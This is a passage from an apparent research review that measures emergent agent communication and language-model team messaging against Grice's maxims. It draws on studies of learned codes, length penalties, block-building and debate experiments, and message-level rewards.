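Chauhan and Bera also tested seven published ways to learn a code, including the losses from 2019. A drone could see which of four areas contained a goal and had to direct a ground vehicle there with two bits per step. Agents that learned from reward alone succeeded 99.8% of the time, and those with the 2019 losses 93.1%, so the agents didn't need the losses to find a code. But the codes were private to the agents that had trained together. In Chauhan and Bera's own version, agents succeeded 98% of the time with the partner they had trained with and 14% with a partner from another run.

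A second task was much harder. Two robot arms had to carry a bar to a target that only one of them could see, again with two bits per step:

| Sender and receiver | Success |
|---|---|
| No messages | 49% |
| Both learn the code from scratch | 56% |
| Sender learns with a receiver already trained on a hand-designed code | 86% |
| Hand-designed code | 94% |

The difference between 49% and 56% could easily be chance. The hand-designed code used no more than two bits, so the channel had enough capacity and the agents' difficulty was in finding a code. This supports Eccles and colleagues' 2019 explanation that each agent struggles to learn until the other has begun to use the channel. A trained receiver helps less than the 86% suggests, because those agents also inherited movement skills and had twice as much training in total. Chauhan and Bera did not try the 2019 losses on this task, where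 those losses would have had more room to help.

Some recent experiments avoid the stalemate by training the receiver on more than reward. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), the receiver is given the right answer after each failure and also learns to imitate the sender's choice of words. The agents in *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025) first learn a vocabulary from labelled examples, then adjust it to communicate more successfully. Both methods let the receiver learn before its partner's messages have led to any reward, but they require a designer who can supply the answers or the vocabulary.

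Other researchers have used positive signalling and positive listening only as measurements. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how similar an agent's messages are when the same kind of event recurs, and how much reward the team gains when communication is on. In one example, an agent that cannot see the prey turns around as soon as another agent broadcasts that it has found the prey.

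*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to the paired losses. It trains language models to play a version of *Among Us*, a game in which one player is secretly an imposter who kills the others. When someone reports a body, the players discuss what they have seen and vote on whom to eject. The paper trains the innocent players, called crewmates, to predict the imposter after every message, and rewards each message by how much it increases the other crewmates' belief in the right answer. Crewmates trained this way won about twice as often as those trained with standard reinforcement learning, which learns from the game's rewards alone.

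Both parts of this method correct a weakness in the 2019 losses. The receiver has to get closer to the truth, whereas any reaction was enough before. The sender gets no reward for a message that is distinctive but irrelevant to the vote, so the reward covers Relation as well as Quantity. This reward can be calculated only because the imposter's identity is available from the game's software during training.

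The reward covers Quality less well. A crewmate that claims to have seen Green commit a murder will earn a reward if Green is the imposter and the others believe the claim, even if the crewmate was in another room. Grice's second Quality maxim forbids this claim because the crewmate lacks adequate evidence for it. To enforce the maxim, a designer would also have to check each claim against what the sender had observed. The game's software could do this because it records what every player sees.

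## Do learned codes avoid saying too much?

Learned codes often carry little more information than the task requires, but their messages tend to be short only when designers penalise length. Surplus information breaches Grice's second maxim of Quantity, and needless length breaches his Manner maxim of brevity. A code can have one fault without the other, as in the parcel task.

### How much information the codes carry

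*Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019) measured surplus information with a number-guessing game. The sender sees a number from 0 to 255, written as 8 bits, and sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 1,024. The receiver sees only the last k bits of the number, so it needs the other 8 − k from the sender to output the whole number. A sender that always transmitted all 8 bits would do just as well as one that sent only the missing bits, because success depends only on the receiver's answer.

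The learned codes nevertheless carried little more information than the receiver needed. Senders saw the same numbers in every version of the game, but their messages carried more information only when the receiver lacked more bits. The same happened with pictures of two handwritten digits, which the receiver had to sort into anywhere from 2 to 100 classes. With four classes, the receiver needed 2 bits, and the codes stayed near that amount even though the vocabulary allowed 10. This was probably because senders worked out the class themselves and sent only that.

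These games had no penalty for sending information, and two of the three training methods included a bonus for varied messages. Kharitonov and colleagues attribute the codes' small amount of surplus information to the difficulty of coordination, since sender and receiver have to learn every extra distinction together. One method lets the sender transmit a blend of symbols during training, and the closer the blend was to a single symbol, the less surplus information the final code carried.

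Sending so little information also made the agents less likely to learn wrong labels, because it left little room to memorise them. The researchers gave some pairs of agents random labels for the digit pictures, which agents can learn only by memorising the pictures. After 200 passes through the data, pairs that trained with nearly single symbols got well under 20% of these labels right, while pairs that trained with looser blends reached 80%.

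The results describe only the runs that succeeded. In the number game, more than half of the runs succeeded with two training methods and about a fifth with the third. Codes were also further from the minimum when messages could be several symbols long. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) later compared codes from many training settings and found a correlation of 0.57 between entropy and task success. Differences in success therefore account for only about a third of the variation in entropy, and the paper does not describe this as strict minimisation.

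### How long the messages are

According to *On the class of coding optimality of human languages* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2025), Zipf's observation that frequent words tend to be short has support in 986 languages, about 14% of those spoken.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, found the reverse in learned codes. Their sender gets one of 1,000 inputs and describes it with up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40, one of which ends the message. The receiver has to name the input. The inputs differ in frequency much as words do, with the most common coming up 13% of the time and the least common a thousandth as often. Successful pairs named more than 99% of the inputs correctly, but nearly every message was close to the maximum length, and the most frequent inputs had the longest messages. The averages below give frequent inputs more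 weight:

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Learned code | 29.40 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Learned code with a penalty on length | 7.22 |
| English words | 3.68 |
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |

The shortest possible code uses the end symbol alone for the most frequent input. It puts one symbol before the end symbol for each of the next 39 inputs, and two for each of the remaining 960.

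If each input has its own message, the learned code and the shortest code carry the same amount of information, about 7.5 bits, which is the entropy of the inputs. The learned code uses 13 times as many symbols, so it violates Grice's call for brevity but not the second Quantity maxim.

The sender in this game faced no penalty for length, so it had no reason to be brief. Untrained senders behaved like random typists, with no preference for long messages. Untrained receivers, however, responded to the long learned messages with more widely separated internal states than they did to English words or the shortest code. Long messages were therefore easier for the receiver to tell apart, so lengthening them improved the pair's results. Frequent inputs presumably got the longest messages because they count most towards the average result. Brevity and clarity, both parts of Manner, conflict here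 because longer messages are clearer to this receiver.

Adding a fixed penalty for each symbol made messages for frequent inputs shorter, as in human languages, but learning slowed and fewer runs succeeded. With a high enough penalty, the agents never learned to communicate.

### A lazy sender and an impatient receiver

Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) used the same game in *LazImpa* to find out which symbols the receiver was using. They replaced each symbol in turn with a random one and checked whether the receiver's answer changed. Messages averaged 29.6 symbols, but only 3.3 of them affected the answer, and these came at the very end.

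The researchers then changed both agents. Their "lazy" sender pays a penalty for each symbol that depends on the pair's current accuracy:

penalty per symbol = accuracy⁴⁵ / 10

The penalty per symbol is less than 0.001 at 90% accuracy but 0.064 at 99%. The sender can therefore try out long messages while the pair is still learning, and has a reason to shorten them once the code works. The "impatient" receiver makes a guess after every symbol, and training reduces its average error over all these guesses. Information near the start of a message helps with more guesses than later information does.

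| Sender | Receiver | Average length, all inputs weighted equally | Frequent inputs get shorter messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 29.6 | No, longer |
| Lazy | Ordinary | Close to 30 | No |
| Ordinary | Impatient | About 20 | Yes |
| Lazy | Impatient | 5.5 | Yes |

The lazy sender failed on its own because it put the informative symbols at the end of its messages. Shortening the messages therefore lowered accuracy, which almost removed the penalty on length. With an impatient receiver, the informative symbols moved to the front, so the sender could drop the end of a message with little risk to accuracy.

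Chaabouni and colleagues had already shortened messages by using a fixed penalty with an ordinary receiver, so an impatient receiver is not strictly necessary. But with frequent inputs weighted more heavily, the combined method's messages averaged only 3.78 symbols, compared with 7.22 under the fixed penalty and 3.55 for words in four human languages. About 40% of the symbols before the end symbol in the combined method's messages still had no effect on the receiver's answer.

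### Usefulness, informativeness and complexity

A penalty on length does not settle how much a code should convey. Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, made this choice part of the training objective. Their agents maximise:

λ_U × U − λ_I × D − λ_C × I(X; C)

The designer sets the three weights, written λ. The terms work as follows:

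- **U, utility,** is the expected reward on the task. Maximising it alone leads to a code that suits the training task but may not work for others.
- **D, distortion,** is the gap between what the sender believes about its input and what a decoder on the receiver's side can reconstruct from the signal. A low D means an informative code, whatever the task. Minimising it alone leads to complete descriptions.
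- **I(X; C), complexity,** is the mutual information between the sender's input X and its signal C. Minimising it alone leads to silence.

Complexity here measures information, not length, so a padded message is no more complex than a short one with the same content. The third term therefore corresponds to the second Quantity maxim and does not encourage brevity.

In the parcel task, naming the colour as well as the room lowers D, the receiver's remaining uncertainty, by 1 bit. It also raises complexity by 1 bit and leaves utility unchanged. The sender should therefore name the colour only if the weight on informativeness, λ_I, is greater than the weight on complexity, λ_C. A designer who gives informativeness a high weight is asking for information that the current task doesn't need.

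In practice, the researchers measured D by the squared error of the reconstruction, so a near miss adds little to D and rough categories can be worthwhile. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, tested this with a game in which the receiver had to tell a target colour from another. As they raised the weight on complexity, the agents used fewer signals and merged neighbouring colours such as yellow and orange. At each level of complexity, the codes were nearly as informative as theoretically possible. They also compared the codes with colour names in 110 human languages, and had to vary the complexity weight to find a similar code for each language.

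In one set of navigation games, a sender directed a receiver to a landmark. Putting more weight on limiting complexity lowered the reward, while putting more weight on informativeness made the agents learn faster.

*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) uses a similar objective without a separate utility term. It measures distortion by how badly a decoder predicts the receiver's next observation from the message and the receiver's own state. This measure is closer to Grice's maxim of Relation, because repeating what the decoder can already predict from the receiver's state does not reduce distortion.

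### A vocabulary learned in context

People can use a general word such as "player" to pick out one person when the setting makes clear whom they mean. Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, asked whether a shared vocabulary could develop from such exchanges. They showed pairs of agents two objects from the same photograph, often similar ones, such as a batter and another baseball player, and identified the target only to the sender. The sender could choose from 3,000 signals that had no meaning at the start.

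The researchers trained 270 pairs of agents with different weights on utility, informativeness and complexity, and gave them no human words. They then showed each sender the target alone and compared its signals with the names English speakers had given the same objects.

| Training objective | Right object chosen | Mismatch with English (0 is a perfect match) | Difference from English in vocabulary size |
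|---|---|---|---|
| Utility alone | 95% | 0.84 | 559 |
| Informativeness alone | 83% | 0.60 | 1,687 |
| Complexity alone | 58% | 0.99 | 381 |
| Best match to English | 72% | 0.55 | 22 |

The best match used weights of 0.005 for utility, 0.98 for informativeness and 0.015 for complexity. Even this small weight on complexity greatly changed the size of the vocabulary.

These agents sacrificed a lot of accuracy. They were right 72% of the time, and guessing would have been right half the time. Utility had so little weight in their objective that raising accuracy to 95% would have added only about 0.001 to it. Gualdoni and colleagues point out that people also fall short of the best possible score when restricted to single words. In ordinary conversation people can add more words, but the agents had no way to combine signals.

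An engineer who only wants the receiver to choose the right object should therefore train on utility alone. However, the resulting code is hard to interpret outside the training task. The receiver's decoder could not use the signal to reconstruct what the target looked like, whereas the code closest to English allowed a fairly accurate reconstruction.

### When leaving something out is efficient

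*Context-Dependent Communication Under Environmental Constraints* (Główka, Zubek and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) studies when agents come to rely on context. The agents' world has nine objects, one for each combination of three shapes and three colours. In each round, the receiver has to pick the target from three randomly chosen objects. Some senders see only the target, while others see all three objects. The receiver compares the signal with each object separately, so it cannot reason about what else the sender might have said.

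Without a penalty on vocabulary, every pair reached top accuracy with signals that each stood for a single object. Senders that could see the context did not use it to get by with fewer signals. Under a penalty that grew with the variety of signals in use, most pairs developed ambiguous ones. Receivers interpreted these correctly in context more than 88% of the time, whereas the best guess without context would have been right only 49% to 78% of the time.

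This much ambiguity does little harm because objects that share a signal usually don't appear together. Suppose two of the nine objects share a signal. When one is the target, the other appears beside it a quarter of the time, and the receiver then has to guess. The receiver therefore makes an error in one out of eight rounds in which either object is the target. Sharing the signal is worthwhile if the benefit of a smaller vocabulary outweighs the harm from these errors.

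With four signals, a sender that sees only the target can reach at most 84% accuracy. A sender that also sees the context can do better by switching signals when a competing object is present. In nine of ten runs with the stronger penalty, senders that saw the context used four signals almost exclusively, and accuracy in this condition still exceeded 88%.

Senders can safely leave out more when the context is predictable. Główka and colleagues cite an experiment in which people invented signals for objects that always shared a colour with the others in view. When senders could see this, their signals stopped encoding colour. Guo and colleagues (2022) likewise found, in *Expressivity of Emergent Languages Is a Trade-Off Between Contextual Complexity and Unpredictability*, that how much a learned code can express depends on how complex and unpredictable the contexts in which it was learned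 were.

### A maxim or a cost?

The number-guessing game seems to be the best evidence that agents follow the second Quantity maxim, because their codes stayed economical with no explicit penalty on information. But one version of the game counts against this interpretation. When the receiver could already see all 8 bits, the messages still carried considerable information, even though the receiver didn't need it. The receiver ignored the messages, and shuffling them between rounds hardly affected its accuracy. A cooperative speaker would have sent nothing. This sender kept sending information because the pressure towards economy came from having to coordinate with a receiver that used the messages, and that pressure disappeared once the receiver could do without them.

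Human brevity may also depend on effort. Chaabouni and colleagues cite experiments in which people using artificial languages preferred longer messages when they took no extra effort. Horn's R principle treats economy as serving the speaker, and avoiding pointless effort fits Grice's view that following the maxims is rational. A length penalty in the training objective therefore doesn't rule out maxim-like behaviour, but brevity alone is weak evidence that an agent takes account of its receiver.

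A sender that adjusts to what the receiver needs at the time would be better evidence, since Grice tied the right amount of information to the current purposes of the exchange. The senders in the number game could not adjust because they were given the number but not which bits the receiver had, and the researchers trained a separate sender and receiver for each version. Główka and colleagues' context-aware senders did adjust from one round to the next, although they began to limit what they sent only under the vocabulary penalty.

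A penalty on one thing also doesn't necessarily make agents economical with another. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (Zhang, 2026) compared learned and fixed codes on a grid of 25 squares, where two agents had to stand on a treasure at the same time. Each could send one of four symbols per step. Pairs that learned their own code took 28.7 steps on average, about a third fewer than the 43.2 taken by pairs whose symbols gave the treasure's direction by a fixed rule. Zhang concludes that the learned code suits the agents' internal processing better.

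But each agent already saw the treasure and its own position. Both could have walked straight to the treasure in at most 8 moves and waited there, without exchanging messages. The experiment included no silent pairs for comparison, so it is unclear how much either code helped. Agents were penalized for steps but not for symbols, so the experiment measured how quickly they completed the task, not how few symbols they used. Zhang also reports an entropy of 2.6 bits for the learned symbols, although four symbols can carry at most 2 bits each.

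Designers may not always want agents to say the minimum. *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints* reports that agents trained to be more informative than their task required coped better with harder tasks and unfamiliar inputs. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) describes the risk that agents settle on the shortest messages that satisfy the training objective, which become inadequate when inputs grow more complex. It also cites work in which agents on noisy channels developed redundant codes that let the receiver recover from errors. Repeating a symbol may be the only way to give the receiver the information it needs on such a channel.

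## Do breaches of the maxims explain failures between language-model agents?

Breaches of Quality and Relation explain some of the failures between language-model agents. The evidence for Quantity and Manner is weaker, and some of the most common failures occur even when no single message is at fault. VanderHoeven and colleagues ran the most direct test, using their block-building game to check whether different breaches lead to different kinds of mistake.

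### The block-building game

Each of the three Directors sees one wall of the goal, a structure of coloured blocks up to three layers high on a three-by-three grid. The Builder sees none of the goal, but everyone can see the board. In each of 20 turns, the Builder receives three instructions and either follows one by placing or removing a single block or asks for clarification. A move fails if it is illegal, such as placing a block with nothing beneath it.

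The researchers gave each turn a correctness score from 0 to 6. A failed move scores 0, a request for clarification 1, and a legal move at least 2. A legal move earns more if it puts the right block in the right place. They also measured completion, the percentage of the goal's blocks correctly in place. Many games start with a layer or a wall already built, so the results below are gains since the start.

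### When a message is actionable

VanderHoeven and colleagues call a message fully actionable if it meets two conditions:

1. **It is admissible.** Everything it asserts is true of the Director's private view, and at least one thing it asserts is not already true on the board.
2. **It is recoverable.** The Builder can work out from it exactly what the Director has left to convey.

They measure the second condition with a ratio. Let A be the facts that the message asserts, D the facts in the Director's view, and R the facts in that view that are neither on the board nor in an earlier message:

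recoverability = |A ∩ D| / |A ∪ R|

The numerator is the number of true statements in the message. The denominator is the number of statements that were either in the message or still to be conveyed by the Director, with each counted once. If the Director has three facts left to convey, a message that states only those three scores 3/3. Leaving one out lowers the score to 2/3, and also adding a false statement lowers it to 2/4.

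Under their theorem, a message is fully actionable only if it follows all four maxims. From this they predicted that different breaches would cause different mistakes. Breaches of Quality and Relation violate the first condition, so moves should fail. Breaches of Quantity and Manner only lower the ratio, so moves should be legal but less often correct. They also expected a more capable Builder to cope better with breaches of Quantity and Manner, but not of Quality and Relation.

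### What the teams achieved

The researchers first measured how well the models did when no model had to share private information. The table compares these games with the normal game, in which the models have separate views.

| Condition | Gain with GPT-4.1-mini | Gain with GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One Builder that sees all three views | 62.4 points | 63.5 points |
| Team in which every agent sees all three views | 10.1 points | 16.1 points |
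| Team with separate views | 5.8 points | 6.5 points |

The single GPT-4.1-mini Builder finished with 92.2% of the blocks in place. A structure has about 23 blocks, so each block accounts for a little over 4 percentage points. The GPT-4.1-mini team with separate views added between one and two blocks in 20 turns.

The need to communicate explains only part of the large drop from the first row to the second. At every step, the single Builder could also choose from three legal moves that the simulator had derived from the real goal, and the teams did not have this help. Comparing the two teams isolates the effect of separating the views. That effect is within the margin of error for GPT-4.1-mini but not for GPT-5.4-mini.

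The researchers then tried to make the Builder interpret messages better. One prompt told it to take messages at face value. Another had it consider four questions based on the maxims: which Director was most informative, whether anything was false or misleading, whether the dialogue was focused on the task, and whether any words were unclear. In some games the Builder also had a tool that interpreted each instruction and estimated how far it would advance the structure. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, the gains were:

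| Builder's prompt | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| No advice on interpretation | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Face value | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| Questions based on the maxims | 8.7 | −0.1 |

With the tool, the maxim questions raised the gain by 2.9 points, or about two thirds of a block, a borderline significant increase (p ≈ 0.05). Without the tool, they gave no gain. That makes sense, because a Builder that cannot see the goal has little basis for judging whether an instruction is false.

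The benefit of the questions also depends on the model and the wording of the prompts. When GPT-5.4-mini played the Directors, the questions made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that its messages were already clear enough for a Builder that reads literally. They also tried two rewordings of each prompt on a small set of structures. The maxim questions beat the face-value prompt 6.8 points to 4.5 with one rewording and lost 4.8 to 9.3 with the other.

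The tool helped more consistently. But if its estimates draw on the finished structure, they give the Builder information that none of the messages contained, so the benefit may not come from better interpretation.

### The evidence for each maxim

VanderHoeven and colleagues examined breaches one maxim at a time, using five Director models: GPT-5.4-mini, the open model Qwen3.5-9B, and three versions of Qwen that they had trained further on messages earlier Builders had acted on. The Builder had the maxim questions and the tool.

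| Maxim | What stood for a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | A judge model finds the colour, size or layer wrong | Moves succeeded more often the more details were right (p < 0.001) |
| Relation | The Builder follows a Director whose wall is already complete | Success fell from 73% to 48% with GPT-4.1-mini as Builder, and from 82% to 65% with GPT-5.4-mini |
| Quantity | The message is long | Almost no correlation with correctness (−0.008 with either Builder) |
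| Manner | The Builder follows a Director that gave two instructions at once | Success in removing blocks changed by less than 2 points with either Builder |

**Quality.** Getting the size right mattered most. This fits the rules of the game, in which a large block needs two free cells, so a wrong size can make a move impossible. A wrong colour usually leads to a legal move with the wrong block. A false message therefore does not always make the move fail, as the theorem predicts. Whether the move fails depends on which detail is false.

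The correlation between Quality and the correctness score is statistically clear but small, at 0.06 to 0.07. Errors in the judge's ratings may be part of the reason. In a sample of ten games, GPT-4.1-mini rated 90% of one trained Director's messages as naming the right layer, while GPT-5.4-mini rated 49% that way.

**Relation.** The drop in success is large, but this test overlaps with the one for Quality. An instruction to change a finished wall is false as well as irrelevant, because it contradicts what the Director who gave it sees. The Builder also chose which instruction to follow, and it may have followed irrelevant ones mainly on turns when the alternatives were poor too.

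**Quantity.** Message length is a poor measure of surplus information. The researchers scaled length separately for each Director, from that model's shortest message to its longest, so a 41-word message from GPT-5.4-mini counts as equal in length to a 601-word message from the original Qwen.

They report that longer messages did significant harm when GPT-4.1-mini was the Builder (p ≈ 0.007). But the correlation between length and failure across all Directors was −0.074, which means longer messages failed slightly less often. A correlation of that size in 1,346 messages has a p-value of about 0.007, so the significant effect seems to be the opposite of the one they report. Longer messages from the original Qwen did fail more often, but that correlation was not significant on its own.

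Length is also a poor guide to whether a message omits something the Builder needs, since even a long message can do so and a short one can be complete.

**Manner.** A message with two clear instructions is not ambiguous in Grice's sense, because the Builder can follow either and both may be right. Almost all the moves in this test succeeded, so it could show little harm from a breach. A better test would have a Director ask the Builder to remove "the red block" when there are two.

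VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that breaches of Quality do the most harm, followed by Relation, Quantity and Manner. They rank the maxims by statistical significance, which depends on the number of observations as well as the size of the effect. Relation has the largest effect in the table, although the tests do not all measure the same outcome. Quantity and Manner may rank low only because the tests for them were weak.

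The comparison between Builders supports the theory better. With GPT-4.1-mini as Builder, 23% of turns ended in a failed move or a request for clarification, compared with 9% for the more capable GPT-5.4-mini. But the share of moves with a correctness score of 5 or more rose only from 24.7% to 25.8%. The stronger Builder mostly turned failures into legal moves that were still not fully correct, as the theory predicts when messages lack the right information. A better receiver can therefore make a sender's errors harder for a designer to notice.

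### How much of the theorem is true by definition

The proof defines each maxim in nearly the same terms as the two conditions. A message satisfies Quality if everything it asserts is in the Director's view, and Relation if it asserts something not yet true on the board. The first condition is that a message satisfies both. A message satisfies Quantity if it asserts nothing outside the view and leaves nothing outstanding, which is exactly when the ratio equals 1. The theorem therefore makes the idea of an actionable message precise, but only the games can provide evidence that following the maxims helps.

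The definitions also blur the distinction on which the predictions rest. Padding is supposed to breach Quantity, but it means asserting something outside the Director's view, which also breaches Quality. The proof treats an ambiguous message as asserting all of its readings, so one false reading makes the message partly false. Of the three, only omission violates the second condition alone. Padding and ambiguity violate the first as well, so they should also lead to failed moves.

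True but useless information violates neither condition. A Director that describes one missing block and then lists every block already in place on its wall still gets full marks if nothing else was outstanding. Grice's second Quantity maxim forbids this kind of surplus.

The ratio is also too strict about omissions. Each wall has nine positions. If each counts as one fact, a message that correctly describes a single block when the board is empty scores 1/9, even though the Builder can place only one block that turn. Grice required as much information as the *current* purposes of the exchange call for. A definition closer to his would count only the facts the next move depends on.

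### Teaching an agent to look for breaches

An agent could use the maxims to catch faults in its instructions before it acts. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh tried this in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*. In their task, a person wants to reach a gem in a grid of locked doors and coloured keys, and gives a GPT-4 agent one instruction. The agent has to infer which gem the person wants, and then fetch keys, open doors or ask a question.

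One version of the agent was given a prompt that set out the maxims and told it to classify each instruction. A request that leaves out a necessary key breaches Quantity. A request for a key that does not exist breaches Quality. "Can you dance?" breaches Relation, and "unlock the red door" breaches Manner if two red doors would work equally well. The agent was told to fill in missing details itself but ask for clarification after any other breach. The second version had no maxims in its prompt.

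| | With the maxims | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 95.3% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy of the options it offered when asking | 97.7% | 90.7% |
| Average length of reply | 228 characters | 401 characters |

The test used 55 instructions, 20 clear and 35 faulty. The agent with the maxims classified 52 correctly and misjudged the other three, all clear, as incomplete. In one example, the person asks for "the red keys" when two red doors block the way to the gem. The agent with the maxims fetched two keys, and the other agent fetched one.

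The gain in task accuracy is large, but it may not be due to the maxims. The prompt that contained them also gave advice specific to this game, such as working out how many keys the doors on the route require. Both versions had 14 worked examples, but only the examples given with the maxims explained what, if anything, was wrong with each instruction. A fairer comparison would give the agent without the maxims the same advice and explanations, leaving out Grice's categories. The paper's first author also scored the replies, including their relevance and clarity.

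The replies from the agent with the maxims may be shorter simply because it wrote its analysis of the instruction in a separate field first, whereas the other agent had to reason in the reply itself. If the count covers only the reply, the agent with the maxims may have written just as much in total.

This agent could check every instruction against a complete map, which may be why the maxims seemed to help it more than they helped the Builder. An agent can easily spot a request for a key that does not exist when its prompt lists all the keys. An agent that depends on its partners for the facts can't make that check. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) also tests prompts that state Grice's maxims, but on questions about implied meanings rather than exchanges between agents.

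### Good messages in teams that fail

VanderHoeven and colleagues judged each message against the view of the Director that sent it. *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026), an earlier study with the same simulator, suggests that this method misses an important cause of failure. In that study, 15 language models played the Directors, always with GPT-4o-mini as the Builder. The Builder could choose from up to five moves that the simulator had already checked against the goal.

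A judge model scored each Director's private reasoning and public message, and whether the messages in a turn were together enough to identify a correct move. The scores for individual reasoning and messages were nearly the same whether or not the Builder then made one of the checked moves. The score for the combined messages was much lower on turns when the Builder did not make one. This difference is partly built into the measure, because whether the messages identify a correct move is nearly the same question as whether the Builder makes one.

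The seven proprietary models wrote better messages on average than the eight open ones (0.64 against 0.50), but their teams made less progress (0.39 against 0.53). Nath and colleagues attribute this to "correction spirals". A Director that makes good use of its own view notices errors that nobody else can see, and asks the Builder to remove blocks. The three Directors may each point to a different block, but the Builder can deal with only one per turn. The weaker teams removed blocks too often even early in the game, before many errors had built up. Across the 15 models, excess removals accounted for 61% of the variation in progress.

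A request to remove a block can be true, relevant and clear without being what the team needs at that moment. The cooperative principle covers this case because it requires each contribution to suit the stage the exchange has reached. But a designer who checks messages one at a time will miss the problem. To apply Quantity here, the designer would have to consider how much the Directors say in total.

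A message can also meet every maxim and still be ignored. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 debates in which teams of language models discussed a problem over several rounds and ended with the wrong answer. The problems ranged from medical questions to coding. For comparison, the study also examined 500 debates that ended with the right answer.

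| Problem found in the debate | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing of the problem | 8% | 60% |
| Any failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |

Bad reasoning and misused evidence were as common in the failed debates as in the others. The failed debates differed in how the agents responded to one another. For example, a team might drop a correct answer because only one agent held it. If that agent stated the answer truthfully, clearly and with good evidence, the fault lies with the receivers, whereas Grice's maxims are mostly about what speakers should do.

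The last row makes the contrast look larger than it is, because a debate that contains an error and ends with the wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to recover. The rows on early agreement and wrong framing are more informative, because a team can agree too early and still be right.

One of the researchers' comparisons does relate to Quality. When agents could retrieve documents, the failure rate on questions that require several facts fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Retrieval gives agents better evidence for what they assert, as the second Quality maxim requires. Neither increasing the team from three agents to seven nor assigning roles or a hierarchy significantly reduced failures.

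### Rewarding messages that follow the maxims

If breaches cause failures, training agents to avoid them should improve results. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, come close to testing this, although their method is not based on Grice. Their agents have to choose the best of four options, each rated −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes. Each agent sees only part of the table of ratings. The method rewards each rating that an agent reports as follows:

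1. A program calculates the probability that each receiver should give to the correct option, before and after the report.
2. The reward is the total gain in the base-2 logarithm of these probabilities. If a report raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two receivers, it is worth 2 bits. A report that tells them nothing new is worth 0.
3. The agent earns this reward only if the report is true and the agent had evidence for it, either from its own part of the table or from a teammate. A lucky guess earns nothing, and an invented rating incurs a penalty.
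4. Every report has a small cost, to discourage repetition.

The third rule enforces both Quality maxims, unlike the reward in the *Among Us* experiment. The second rule covers Relation and the first Quantity maxim, because it rewards only information that helps receivers identify the best option. The fourth discourages surplus information.

Chen and colleagues trained three small language models this way and tested them on seven other teamwork tasks. Average scores rose by 3.5 to 4.6 points per task. Models trained in the same environment but rewarded only for the team's final result improved by 0.2 to 1.6 points. Feedback on individual messages therefore seems to teach agents something that feedback on the final result does not. But the method also rewards agents for asking useful questions and using what they hear, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from rewarding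 good reports.

The trained agents' conversations suggest that the other rewards mattered. After training, agents ignored a teammate's input in 22.8% of conversations, down from 26.3%, and went ahead without a clarification they needed in 32.0%, down from 36.4%. Two faults closer to Quantity did not improve. Chen and colleagues found that agents withheld information in 18.5% of conversations before training and 18.7% after, and repeated steps in about 85% both times. On one task, however, a direct count showed that all three models disclosed more of their private facts after training, and the largest model's share rose from 68.5% to 74.3%.

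## How much should agents tell one another, and in what form?

A designer can decide what agents' messages may contain instead of training the agents to choose better messages. An agent could pass on everything it wrote while working, a summary, a bare conclusion, a probability or a list of facts. Four studies from 2026 compare options like these. None cites Grice, so reading their results through the maxims is this report's interpretation.

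### Why surplus words are expensive

Grice noted that surplus information may do no more than waste time, but between language models the waste multiplies. A team usually keeps a shared history of its messages, and each agent has to process that history before writing its own. Suppose a team takes 20 turns and writes 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in each. The agents write 20,000 tokens in total but read 190,000, because the second turn requires reading one earlier message, the third requires reading two, and so on up to 19. Over 40 turns, the writing doubles to 40,000 tokens and the reading roughly quadruples to 780,000.

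A long history can also fill a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, before the team has finished. The block-building game produced little evidence that long messages confuse a receiver, so saving resources is the stronger argument for brevity. As with learned codes, agents have little incentive to be brief unless a designer penalises length or restricts what they send.

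### Actions, evidence and results

*What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) compares five common kinds of message in two kinds of team. In the first, two agents split ten paragraphs, and each holds one of the two needed to answer a question. In the second, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in a fixed order on mathematics, science or general-knowledge problems.

| What each agent passes on | Two agents with split evidence | Four agents in sequence |
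|---|---|---|
| Everything, including its reasoning | Not the best | The most expensive, and well behind the best |
| Shorter output, written with the model's reasoning mode off | Good | Weak |
| Its conclusion only | Weak | Fairly good |
| A brief summary | Sometimes good with the smallest model, unreliable with larger ones | The same |
| Its work product only, such as the plan | Often the most accurate, but about three times the tokens | Good with larger models, weaker with the smallest |

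No kind of message was best in every setting, which fits Grice's view that the right amount of information depends on the purpose of the exchange. When agents work in a fixed sequence, a bare conclusion is enough, because each agent knows from the order what to do with it. An agent with half the evidence also needs to know what its partner has seen and what is still missing. When agents sent only the work product, without the surrounding remarks, they missed the cues that they could stop and unexpectedly kept talking for more turns.

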